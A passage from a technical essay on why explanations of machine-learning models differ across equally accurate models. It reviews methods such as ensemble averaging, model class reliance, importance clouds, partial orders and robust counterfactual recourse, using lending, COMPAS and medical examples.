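Paillard and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations with neural networks and random forests. They then used LOCO to find blood proteins that predict body mass index in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank. An ensemble of ten boosted models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for its members on average. Two proteins linked to insulin and body fat were clearly important in the ensemble, but their importances were hard to distinguish from zero when averaged over the individual models.

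The advantage nearly disappeared for permutation importance. It disappears completely for integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method, and for signed SHAP values. Both methods are linear in the model, so explaining the ensemble gives the same values as averaging the explanations of its members. For SHAP, the reasons to deploy an ensemble are therefore that the explanation then describes the model in use and that the ensemble usually predicts better than its members.

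Caraker and colleagues found that a boosted model with 2,000 trees had a stability of only 0.956, and they present this as evidence against explaining a single ensemble. But the trees in that model depended on one another, whereas Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging separately trained models. For signed SHAP values, averaging the models is the same as seed averaging, which had a stability of 0.977.

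Averaging more models makes the explanations of two ensembles more similar if both use the same training procedure, but it does not remove differences caused by the procedures themselves. Suppose loan default depends only on income, and the debt ratio is closely correlated with income. Trees that can use both features will mostly split on income. If each tree is given only a random subset of the features, as in DASH, some trees have to use the debt ratio instead, and later trees may only partly correct this before training stops. Two lenders using these different procedures could each average hundreds of models and get explanations that barely change with the seed, but still disagree about how much the debt ratio matters.

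## Can one report what all good models agree on?

Averaging gives each feature a single number, which depends on how often the training procedure produces each kind of model. A lender could instead consider every good model (the Rashomon set) and report only what is true of all of them. Such a report might give the lowest and highest importance of a feature across these models, or list the pairs of features whose order of importance is the same in every model.

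### The range of a feature's importance

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling the feature's values across cases. Model reliance is the ratio

$$MR_j(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with feature } j \text{ scrambled}}{\text{error of } f}.$$

A reliance of 1 means scrambling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

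This range can be very wide for correlated features. The earlier models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ show this when the features have a correlation of 0.9 and the noise has variance 1. Scrambling $x_1$ raises the error of $2x_1$ from 1.2 to 8.8, a reliance of 7.3. It raises the error of $x_1 + x_2$ from 1 to 3 and leaves the error of $2x_2$ unchanged. Among all linear models with error within 0.2 of the best, reliance on each feature ranges from about 1 to 7.3.

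Most classes contain too many models to check one by one, so Fisher and colleagues compute bounds on reliance. For the lower bound, they choose a number $\gamma \ge 0$ and find the model that minimises $\gamma$ times the error plus the scrambled error. If the minimum is $m$, every model with an error of at most $\ell$ has a reliance of at least $m/\ell - \gamma$. Trying other values of $\gamma$ can tighten the bound. The upper bound is harder to compute because one of the two errors gets a negative weight. Fisher and colleagues solve both problems for linear and kernel models but leave them open for neural networks.

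They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Since they could not inspect COMPAS, they studied models that predict its scores for violent reoffending. They used data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with a flexible class of kernel regressions and a tolerance of 10% of the cross-validated error. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, taken together, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

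Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex are probably not the dominant factors in the score, assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. The two estimated ranges do not overlap, but sampling uncertainty extends the range for race and sex up to 1.73 and the other range down to 1.62. The extended ranges overlap, so they do not prove that every good model relies less on race and sex.

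The range is wide partly because scrambling a feature breaks its link with its near-duplicates. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which exchanges values of $x_1$ only between cases with the same $x_2$. In the example, this lowers the reliance of $2x_1$ on $x_1$ from 7.3 to 1.6, and that of $x_1 + x_2$ from 3 to 1.4. As with conditional SHAP, it is hard to find enough matching cases.

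### Importances that trade off

In the linear example, every model within the tolerance has a reliance above 2.5 on at least one of the two features. The separate ranges don't show this, because both start at about 1, the value for a feature the model ignores. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by recording the importances of all features together in a variable importance cloud, which has one point for each good model and one coordinate for each feature. The three models above become the points (7.3, 1), (1, 7.3) and (3, 3). A downward slope in a plot of two features shows that a good model can replace one with the other.

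For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin find the best model, draw 500 sets of coefficients around it and discard those with too much error. They fit an ellipsoid to the rest, draw again from a slightly larger ellipsoid, and repeat until the boundary of the fitted ellipsoid settles.

Dong and Rudin tried this on 7,214 Broward County defendants, predicting who would reoffend within two years. Some good models did not rely on race. Reliance on race reached about 1.05 and reliance on prior record reached 1.13, but no model reached both. When reliance on race was near its maximum, reliance on prior record was between 1.025 and 1.075. Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to matter only when prior record does not. This overstates a pattern they describe as a slight slope, since the models that relied most on race relied on prior record about as much.

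A cloud can also help an analyst choose a model. In a survey about coffee-shop coupons for drivers, Dong and Rudin distrusted the answers about whether the driver had an urgent destination. They found a model whose reliance on that feature was 1.06 instead of 1.10, but its loss was 3% higher.

### Overlapping ranges with a fixed order

In the coupon data, good models' reliance on having no urgent destination ranged from 1.06 to 1.16, and their reliance on whether the shop lay in the driver's direction ranged from 1.03 to 1.07. Because the ranges overlap, they cannot show whether any good model relied more on direction than on having no urgent destination. The model that relied least on having no urgent destination still relied on it more than on direction, at 1.06 versus 1.05.

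A small example shows what the ranges leave out. Suppose a lender has three good models with these importances:

| Model | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Range | 0.30–0.50 | 0.20–0.42 | 0.25–0.35 |

The ranges for income and the debt ratio overlap between 0.30 and 0.42, yet income is more important in every model. Someone who saw only the ranges could not rule out a good model with 0.30 for income and 0.42 for the debt ratio. The order of the debt ratio and credit history differs between models, so the most the lender can report is that income ranks above both.

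Comparing ranges loses the most information when two importances rise and fall together across good models. An example is a linear model with two features, a tolerance of 0.01 and the input (1, 1). At a correlation of 0.9 between the features, the earlier formula shows that good models can rank them in different orders if the best coefficients differ by less than 0.45. The ranges of the two attributions overlap if the coefficients differ by less than 0.46, so comparing ranges is almost as good as comparing the features within each model. At a correlation of −0.9, the threshold for different orders falls to 0.10, while the threshold for overlap stays at 0.46. If the best coefficients differ by 0.3, the ranges therefore overlap even though every good model ranks the features in the same order.

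### Partial orders

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, report only the comparisons on which all good models agree. For a prediction at input $x$, they rank feature $j$ at least as high as feature $i$ if

$$|\phi_i(f, x)| \le |\phi_j(f, x)| \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon).$$

One method first removes any feature whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. It then ranks the remaining features in a partial order, leaving two features unranked if good models disagree about their order. Every comparison in the partial order also holds for the average attributions of any group of good models, though the partial order may omit much of the average's ranking.

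To check whether all good models rank two features in the same order, Laberge and colleagues search for the good model that most favours the opposite order. For linear models, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid, and a formula gives the answer. For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made from at least $m$ of them, with $m$ large enough to keep the error within the tolerance. They compute the difference between the two features' attributions in each tree and average the $m$ smallest differences. If this average is positive, all of these forests rank the two features in the same order.

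They tested the method on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They allowed an error of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best, which gave forests of at least 798 trees. For one person, the predicted probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, but education ranked first and marital status second in every forest. Age, occupation and working hours came next, in an order that varied between forests. Overall, the partial orders kept 54% of the statements about signs and order that a single model would give.

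For another person, no forest gave sex much weight. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could argue in court that none of its models could rely on gender. The result does not support this argument because it covers only one person's prediction and forests built from those 1,000 trees. A different algorithm might use sex more, and a feature such as family relationship can act as a proxy for sex.

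In a test on house prices, Laberge and colleagues removed features until no pair was strongly correlated, because they expected correlated features to cause more disagreement. The test therefore does not show how much of a partial order would remain with strongly correlated features, which is when lenders most need one.

#### Does one dissenting model matter?

If 999 good models rank income above the debt ratio and one does the reverse, the partial order leaves the two features unranked. Laberge and colleagues defend requiring unanimity partly because it prevents cycles, which a majority rule can produce. Suppose three models rank features in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

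They also argue that the model that differs from the others is just as acceptable, and that if it were less accurate, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it. In one of their simulations, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were interchangeable, but four of five neural networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$. The fifth, which did not, had the second-lowest test error.

This argument is convincing for a researcher asking what the data can establish, but less so for a lender that only wants a ranking likely to stay the same after retraining. If 98% of siblings agree on an order, the lender would probably want to report it. Unanimity also depends on how many siblings are sampled. As in the earlier example, a sample of 100 would usually include at least one that disagrees, but all the siblings in a sample of 20 would agree 67% of the time. A lender could therefore make a partial order look more informative by training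 fewer models.

### When the data change

Each of these reports describes the good models for one data set. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found that the set of good models can change greatly when the data change slightly. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated data set of 124 rows, and the number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured importance as a difference, so 0 meant no importance. Across the good models, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would call the feature dispensable based on the first sample but essential based on the second.

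Their Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) averages over such samples. For each bootstrap sample, they find all the good models and calculate the share in which feature $j$ has an importance of at most $k$. RID is the average of these shares:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac{\text{number of } f \in \mathcal{R}_D \text{ with importance of } j \le k}{\text{number of } f \in \mathcal{R}_D}\right],$$

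where $\mathcal{R}_D$ is the Rashomon set for bootstrap sample $D$. Each sample has equal weight, however many good models it has. If a feature matters in all ten good models of one sample and in 2,000 of the 10,000 in another, the average share is 60%. With 738 bootstrap samples, the estimate for a given $k$ is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% probability. That limit still depends on the original data, so more bootstrap samples cannot make up for too few rows.

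Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes. The interval from RID contained the feature's importance to the true function in 95% of checks on new data. Each of the other methods missed it almost every time for at least one feature. They also repeated the analysis on 50 new data sets from each process and measured how much the intervals overlapped, with 1 meaning identical. For the noisy processes, the median overlap was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both model class reliance and importance clouds. Model class reliance was at a disadvantage because its interval depends on the two most extreme models.

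They then used sparse decision trees to look for genes linked to high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. The gene LINC00486, which no one had previously linked to HIV, ranked first. On average over the bootstrap samples, 78.4% of good trees relied on it. But in 96.2% of the samples, the range of model class reliance included zero, so at least one good tree gained nothing from the gene. This counts against Donnelly and colleagues' claim that the result is strong evidence that good models need the gene. The result still makes LINC00486 a reasonable candidate for laboratory tests, but the cells came from only two donors, and resampling cells cannot show whether the finding would hold in other people.

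### Features that nobody recorded

All the good models may also lack the same important feature, a problem known as unobserved confounding. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to this case.

Suppose repayment depends partly on whether an applicant has a guarantor, which the lender does not record. One rule then predicts repayment for applicants with a guarantor, and another for those without. Neither rule is necessarily among the best models of the recorded data, so an ordinary Rashomon set may exclude both. But suppose half of all applicants have a guarantor, and the rule for them is always right for that half and wrong for 40% of the other applicants. Its error across all applicants is then 20%, so a Rashomon set that allows errors of up to 20% contains it.

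The method therefore enlarges the Rashomon set until it should contain the correct rule for every hidden group. It reports the lowest and highest importance in the larger set, then widens that range to allow for sampling error and differences between the groups. The analyst has to supply two numbers that cannot be estimated from the recorded data: the highest error that any group's rule would have over the whole population, and the most that a feature's importance to such a rule could differ between its own group and everyone else.

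Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four data sets with an artificial hidden feature, using samples of 100 to 500,000 cases. The range contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. But they gave the method the correct values of both numbers, so the tests do not show how well it works when an analyst has to guess them.

They also applied it to data on credit risk, where their best decision tree was 71% accurate. Every nearly optimal tree relied on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. When the set also included trees that were 68% accurate, some did not rely on the score, even assuming no difference in importance between hidden groups. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score. The calculation shows only that a modest amount of missing information could be enough to make the score unnecessary, not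 that banks could collect a feature with that information.

### Choosing the tolerance and the model class

A report on all good models depends heavily on what counts as good. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the range of linear models' reliance on $x_1$ changes as follows:

| Tolerance | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 7.3 |

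With a tolerance of 0.01, every good model needs $x_1$. With a tolerance of 0.20, some can ignore it.

Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of statements that survive against the tolerance and looking for an "elbow" in the curve, so that a slightly higher tolerance would not overturn the conclusions. However, this bases the tolerance partly on how many statements survive, which has little to do with whether the data can distinguish the models. They acknowledge that no one has a clear rule for choosing the tolerance.

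The sample size offers a less arbitrary way to set the tolerance. A bound in the 2026 work on unrecorded features limits how far a model's error in the sample may exceed its true error. With 10,000 cases and a million candidate trees, there is a 90% probability that the excess is at most 2.8 percentage points for all the trees at once. A much smaller tolerance could exclude the tree that is best in the population. The bound is conservative, and a lender may also want to include slightly worse models that are easier to justify.

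The model class can matter as much as the tolerance. In Dong and Rudin's data on reoffending, gender was less important than age in logistic regressions but more important in decision trees. In the COMPAS study, the upper limit of 3.61 was the highest reliance of any model in the class, good or bad, because regularisation ruled out higher values, so a broader class could have produced a higher limit.

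Fisher and colleagues also simulated what happens when the model class does not contain the true function, by fitting linear models to curved relationships and checking how often the intervals contained the true function's reliance. Under moderate curvature, intervals from model class reliance remained accurate while ordinary bootstrap intervals began to fail, but they were two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. With stronger curvature, both failed. More data generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong answer.

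### Finding all the good models

An analyst can describe the Rashomon set exactly for linear regression, but for most other model classes the number of models grows too quickly. Five yes-or-no features already allow more than four billion ways to assign a yes-or-no prediction to every combination of values. Dong and Rudin's search for good trees avoids checking them all by starting with the best tree, making the changes to its predictions that reduce accuracy least, and stopping when the error exceeds the tolerance.

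Recent algorithms can handle larger problems. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method for listing trees in order of their score, which combines error with a penalty for size. An analyst who stops it early still has every tree within a smaller tolerance. The method requires yes-or-no features, so a lender would first have to divide income into bands. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) introduces an algorithm that estimates the set. It finds nearly all the good trees and is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Any tree it misses could disagree with the others, so ranges from an incomplete set may be too narrow, and partial orders may include comparisons that not all good trees support.

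For neural networks, analysts usually have to train a sample of models. Changing only the seed explores a small part of the set of good models, as the random forests illustrate. Suppose the difference between two features' attributions varies normally across trees with standard deviation $\sigma$. Out of 1,000 trees, the 798 with the lowest differences form a forest whose average difference is $0.35\sigma$ below the mean. Retraining a forest of 1,000 trees with a new seed typically moves the average by only $0.03\sigma$. If the mean difference is $0.2\sigma$, retraining will almost never reverse the order of the two features, even though some good forests reverse it.

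Apicella and colleagues varied the initial weights, data order and dropout separately, and found that the sample of models also depends on which of these is random. Laberge and colleagues propose training a few networks to be as different as possible, but leave the method to future work.

### Agreement and causation

Even if an analyst could find every good model, and all of them relied on the same feature, this would not show that the feature causes the outcome. The feature could be a proxy for a cause that the data do not record.

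Fisher and colleagues show when model reliance does have a causal meaning. Let $T$ be a yes-or-no treatment, $C$ the other features, and $f_0$ the true average outcome given $T$ and $C$. Suppose that $C$ accounts for every common cause of treatment and outcome, and that people with any values of $C$ could be either treated or untreated. For squared error,

$$MR_T(f_0) = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\sigma^2} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \Bigl[ \bar\tau_t^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\tau(C) \mid T = t) \Bigr],$$

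where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\tau(C)$ is the average effect for people with features $C$, and $\bar\tau_t$ is the average effect among people with $T = t$. The formula applies to the true function, so the range from model class reliance has this meaning only if the set contains a good model with the same reliance.

Even then, reliance does not show whether the treatment helps. Suppose a random half of people receive the treatment and the noise variance is 1. If the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1, the reliance is $1 + 0.25 \times (1 + 1) = 1.5$. If it raises the outcome by 1 for half of the people and lowers it by 1 for the rest, the average effect is zero, but the reliance is still 1.5.

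## Can explanations be made to survive retraining?

Averages and partial orders change what a lender reports but not how it trains its models. A lender could instead try to make each retrained model resemble the last one, or give applicants advice that still works after the model changes.

### Fixing the seed

The simplest approach is to use the same random seed every time. If the data, settings and software are also the same, training normally produces the same model, so an exact explanation stays the same too. An auditor can repeat the whole process and check the result.

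Fixing the random seed still leaves the explanation arbitrary. In the earlier example, income ranked above the debt ratio in 14 of the 20 models and below it in the other 6. A lender who fixes the seed gets the same one of these models every time, but the other 19 fit the data just as well.

A fixed seed also gives little protection when the data change, which is a common reason for retraining. The seed determines the sequence of random numbers, but the applicants each tree sees also depend on the rows in the data, so adding a few rows can change all the later subsamples. In Caraker and colleagues' experiment with XGBoost, many pairs of features were still unstable when the seed was fixed and only the rows varied.

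### Training choices that limit the change

Some settings make a model less sensitive to changes in its data. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how much a neural network's explanations change when it is fine-tuned on slightly different data. In their theory, the explanation is the gradient of the output with respect to the features.

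They begin by limiting how far the network's weights $\theta$ can move:

$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C.$$

Here $d(D_1, D_2)$ is the average distance between matched rows of the old and new data, $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the input, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. The constant $C$ is small if both networks reach about the same loss. If the data have hardly changed, the old weights still fit well. The penalty makes the loss rise steeply away from the new optimum, so weights that still fit well must be close to it. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term.

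The average change in the gradient is at most the change in the weights times a sensitivity factor. For a network with one hidden layer and independent, normally distributed inputs, this factor is at most $\lVert\theta\rVert + \beta\,\phi(\theta)$, where $\beta$ is the maximum curvature of the activation function and $\phi(\theta)$ measures the combined strength of the paths from inputs to output. Strong weight decay and smooth activation functions should therefore make explanations more stable.

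The theory assumes that training finds a unique optimum for each data set, which rules out variation from the random seed. If the data stay the same, the bound is zero and all the trained models are identical. The proof also requires the loss without the penalty to curve upwards at the optimum, which neural networks do not guarantee. Meyer and colleagues intend the bounds as a qualitative guide.

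Weight decay can reduce how much a linear model's attributions change on retraining without preserving their order. The earlier sample, with covariances of 1.92 and 1.88, gave coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8. Suppose a new sample swaps the covariances, so the coefficients become 0.8 and 1.2. If the lender instead minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the coefficients are 1.05 and 0.85 in the old sample and 0.85 and 1.05 in the new one. The attributions at (1, 1) then change half as much between samples, and the mean squared error in each sample rises by only 0.0115, but the two features still swap ranks.

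#### Tests on shifted data

Meyer and colleagues tested these ideas on networks with five layers of 50 units. They used World Health Organization (WHO) data on countries' health and economies, loan applications from a data set called HELOC, and census records. They shifted the loan and census data by adding random noise to the training rows. For the WHO data, they trained one network on the years before 2012 and another on all years.

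The table gives the WHO results for networks that were retrained instead of fine-tuned. ReLU is the standard activation function, and softplus is a smooth version of it that curves less sharply when $\beta$ is smaller. The SHAP columns give the average share of top features that kept their sign and stayed at the top, and the share of cases in which the whole top set (probably the top three features) did so.

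| Network | Change in gradient | Top SHAP features kept | Whole top set kept | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 | 52% | 19% | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.150 | 56% | 21% | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.003 | 67% | 29% | 92.5% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.102 | 61% | 23% | 93.2% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 0.076 | 65% | 28% | 92.6% |

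Strong weight decay reduced the change in the gradient by 99% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but the whole top set still changed in 71% of cases. Weight decay probably made the gradients smaller, which reduces the distance between them without making the order of their components more stable.

Even this limited agreement came from networks that started with the same initial weights. Meyer and colleagues kept the weights the same because earlier work had shown that attributions change with the seed. Their results therefore apply to a lender who fixes the seed and updates the data. They do not show whether weight decay would make attributions agree between networks trained from different seeds.

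Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the old network instead of training a new one. With ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the weights moved by 1.53 after fine-tuning and 3.50 after retraining, but the gradient changed only slightly less after fine-tuning (0.122) than after retraining (0.150). Fine-tuning keeps the new model close to the old one, so it also preserves any arbitrary reliance on income rather than the debt ratio.

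Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data also made explanations more stable. In XGBoost tree models, stronger regularisation made SHAP values more stable, but shallower trees did not consistently help.

### Using explanations during training

A more direct approach makes agreement between explanations part of the training objective. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, trained ten neural networks together, with different seeds or orders of the training data. A small additional network, the discriminator, took a SHAP explanation as input and predicted which of the ten networks it came from.

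Training alternates between two kinds of epoch, or pass through the data. In one, the discriminator learns to tell the networks apart. In the other, the ten networks learn to predict the outcome and to make the discriminator fail, by minimising

$$\sum_{i} \Bigl[ \text{CE}\bigl(m_i(x), y\bigr) - \beta\, \text{CE}\bigl(D(E_i(x)), i\bigr) \Bigr],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $m_i(x)$ is the prediction of network $i$, $E_i(x)$ is its explanation, and $D$ is the discriminator. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1. The final model averages the ten predictions.

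Watson and colleagues compared separate training runs, repeating the whole procedure with new seeds and new data orders. Their consistency score, which has a maximum of 1, is higher when two models are harder to tell apart by their explanations. Three of the four data sets were medical, covering breast tumours, patients at a Saudi hospital and patients at a Boston hospital. The fourth described the genomes of about 13,000 organisms. In the table, "single" means an ordinary network and "ensemble" means ten networks trained together. Performance is measured by $R^2$ for the blood sugar regression, by AUROC (how well a model ranks cases by risk) for mortality, and by per cent accuracy for everything else.

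| Task | Consistency, single | Consistency, ensemble | Performance, single | Performance, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| High blood sugar | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| Blood sugar level | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| DNA type | 0.34 | 0.56 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Kingdom of organism | 0.22 | 0.29 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| Hospital mortality | 0.02 | 0.10 | 78.0 | 77.3 |

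The largest increase in consistency that Watson and colleagues highlight, 315%, was from 0.02 to 0.10 for mortality, where the explanations remained easy to tell apart. The highest consistency, 0.94, came with the largest loss of accuracy, from 83.1% to 72.3%, which few hospitals would accept for a more consistent explanation. That is a 13% drop, although they describe performance as always within 10% of the single networks.

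Much of the gain also depends on averaging. When Watson and colleagues took one network at random from each trained ensemble, it was less consistent than an ordinary network on five of the six tasks. Ordinary ensembles were less consistent than the new ones, so the discriminator seems to contribute. But it doesn't produce a single network that a hospital could retrain without changing its explanations.

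Another weakness of the discriminator is that it is given the explanation but not the patient. Suppose one network's explanations give blood pressure as the main reason for Ann's prediction and age for Bob's, while another network's do the reverse. Both networks produce the same two explanations overall, so the discriminator cannot tell the networks apart, even though each patient's main reason differs between them. The consistency score has the same weakness, so a high score does not guarantee that individual patients would keep their explanations after retraining.

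### Fixing the form of the explanation

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose building the explanation into the model. They point out that equally good models can receive contradictory post-hoc explanations, and try to address this by deciding before training which concepts an explanation can mention, what counts as an absent input, and how contributions combine.

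Their language model, Steerling-8B, uses a list of more than 33,000 named concepts, such as topics and tones of writing. It learns by filling in masked words, so it has a trained response to missing text. Its score for each possible output word $y$ is a sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \hat u^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y,$$

where $k_i$ is how strongly the model detects named concept $i$, $K_i$ is the vector it has learned for that concept, and $W_y$ is the vector for the output word. The term $\hat u$ combines "unknown" concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Each concept's contribution to the score is exact. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

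Madsen and colleagues accept that different training runs give different parameters, but stress that the form of the explanation stays the same. The two lending models from earlier show that this isn't enough for an explanation to survive retraining. Both use the same features, measure contributions from the same means and add them up in the same way, but one gives the applicant 0.6 for the debt ratio and 0.3 for income, while the other reverses those values.

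The same thing can happen with concepts. Suppose that "politics" and "elections" always occur together and the model detects both with strength 1. The model then makes the same prediction whether the two concepts add 2 and 0 to a word's score or 1 and 1. The model is trained on labels for when each concept is present, which should make $k_i$ similar across runs, but the labels do not determine how it divides the effect between the two vectors $K_i$.

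The paper does not establish how often explanations survive retraining. Its four interpretability metrics measure how well a model detects the labelled concepts, how independent the known and unknown concepts are, how much of each prediction goes through concepts, and whether each concept's vector points to words that match its name. Each metric describes one model, so a model could score well on all four even if another trained on the same data gave the same text a different main concept. A direct test would be to train two models with different seeds and compare how much each concept contributes to the same outputs.

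After the final stage of training, 89% of the prediction went through concepts, but this figure includes unknown concepts. These have no names or labels, so an unknown concept in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

Fixing the form of explanations makes them easier to compare across models. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts in a trained model, produced different sets of features with different seeds. With a shared list of concept names, a researcher can at least check whether "elections" contributes equally in two models.

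Training on masked text could also make explanations agree more. Lin, Covert and Lee's bounds showed that sibling models can differ most on unrealistic filled-in inputs, and this training should make them more likely to agree on masked inputs. However, Steerling-8B's input attributions add up gradients along a path from the mask to the actual word, and the model is trained on the two ends of this path but not on the blends of mask and word in between.

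### Advice that fails after retraining

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have reversed a decision. For a model $M$ and an applicant $x$, it is an input $c$, usually as close to $x$ as possible, for which $M(c) \ne M(x)$. A refusal letter only has to describe the model that made the decision, but an applicant who follows a counterfactual will reapply later, when a different model may be in use.

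Suppose a lender looks only at the debt ratio. The deployed model approves applicants with a ratio of 40 or less, and a second model trained on the same data approves those with 37 or less. The models disagree only about applicants between 37 and 40, so they could easily be equally accurate. Both refuse an applicant with a ratio of 45. The deployed model's nearest counterfactual is a ratio of 40, so the lender advises a reduction of 5 points. If the applicant reaches 40 after the lender has switched to the second model, the lender will refuse the loan again.

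Advising a ratio of 37 would satisfy both models but demand a reduction of 8 points. With many siblings, the lender can choose how reliable the advice should be. If the siblings' limits are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2, the options include:

| Recommended ratio | Reduction from 45 | Siblings that would approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5 points | 50% |
| 38 | 7 points | 84% |
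| 36.7 | 8.3 points | 95% |
| 35.3 | 9.7 points | 99% |

Advice that is nearly certain to work requires applicants to reduce their ratio by almost twice as much as advice that works half the time. Many applicants don't need the extra reduction, because half of the sibling models would approve a ratio of 40.

When models use more features, reliable advice may involve changing other features as well as making larger changes. The two earlier lending models both gave an applicant a score of 0.9, above the limit of 0.5. Lowering the debt ratio by 10 points is enough to meet the limit under the deployed model, but the retrained model would still give a score of 0.7. Lowering the debt ratio by 6.7 points and raising income by 6.7 thousand meets the limit under both models.

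### Looking for changes that many models accept

A lender rarely knows how the limits vary, but it can train several siblings and look for a change that all of them accept. Checking more models makes the advice more demanding. In the one-feature example, the lowest limit among 10 siblings averages 36.9, and the lowest among 100 averages 35.0.

It also makes the advice more reliable for a model the lender hasn't trained yet. If the lender recommends the lowest of 10 limits, a new sibling refuses the applicant only if its own limit is the lowest of the 11, and the probability of that is 1 in 11. With 100 siblings, the probability is 1 in 101. This calculation doesn't hold if the lender retrains on new data and the limits shift.

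*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier approaches. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that counterfactuals resembling real data are more likely to hold across models than the nearest possible ones. In the example, a typical approved applicant might have a ratio of 30, which almost every sibling would accept, but the ratio has to fall by 15 points to get there. Leofante and colleagues developed an algorithm that takes a set of neural networks and finds counterfactuals proven to work for all of them. Jiang and colleagues note that such counterfactuals are harder for people to achieve and that one valid for every model may not be feasible.

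### Argumentative ensembling

Jiang and colleagues relax the requirement that all models accept the advice. Their method selects a group of models that agree on the decision and accept one another's advice. It borrows from computational argumentation, a field that studies how to choose consistent sets of claims when some claims conflict. The main version works as follows:

1. Each model classifies the applicant and supplies one counterfactual.
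2. The lender tests every counterfactual on every model.
3. The method records a conflict between two models if they disagree about the applicant, and between a model and a counterfactual if the counterfactual would not change that model's decision. It also links each model to its own counterfactual, so that the two stay together.
4. If the lender prefers some models, for example because they are more accurate, a conflict counts only against the less preferred side. Between equally preferred models, it counts against both.
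5. The method finds groups that have no internal conflicts and can answer every conflict from outside with one of their own.
6. It picks the largest group. The models in this group determine the decision, and their counterfactuals become the advice.

Suppose three equally preferred models have limits of 40, 39 and 36, and all refuse the applicant with a ratio of 45. Each model takes its counterfactual from the nearest past applicant it would approve. If the nearest past applicants have ratios of 38 and 35, the counterfactual is 38 for the first two models and 35 for the third. The third model would reject 38, so the method has to choose between a group with the first two models and 38, and a group with the third model and 35. It picks the larger group and advises 38.

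All three models would have accepted 35, but the method cannot add 35 to the larger group without also adding the third model, which rejects 38. So it recommends a smaller change valid for two models instead of a larger one valid for all three.

The choice of counterfactuals matters too. If each model's counterfactual were exactly at that model's limit, any two models with different limits would conflict, because the counterfactual at the higher limit would fail under the model with the lower one. Each group would then contain only one model, and the method would offer no protection against retraining.

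#### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on data about loan approval, reoffending and credit risk. For each data set, they trained 150 small neural networks of five sizes, with different seeds and training rows, then drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 of them. They used a nearest-neighbour method to find counterfactuals.

The experiments compared argumentative ensembling with two extensions of majority voting. One returns the counterfactuals of all models in the majority, and almost always included at least one that another majority model rejected. The other keeps only counterfactuals that every model in the majority accepts, and found none for up to 70% of test cases. Argumentative ensembling always returned at least one counterfactual, and every model in the chosen group accepted it. In most cases the group contained more than one model.

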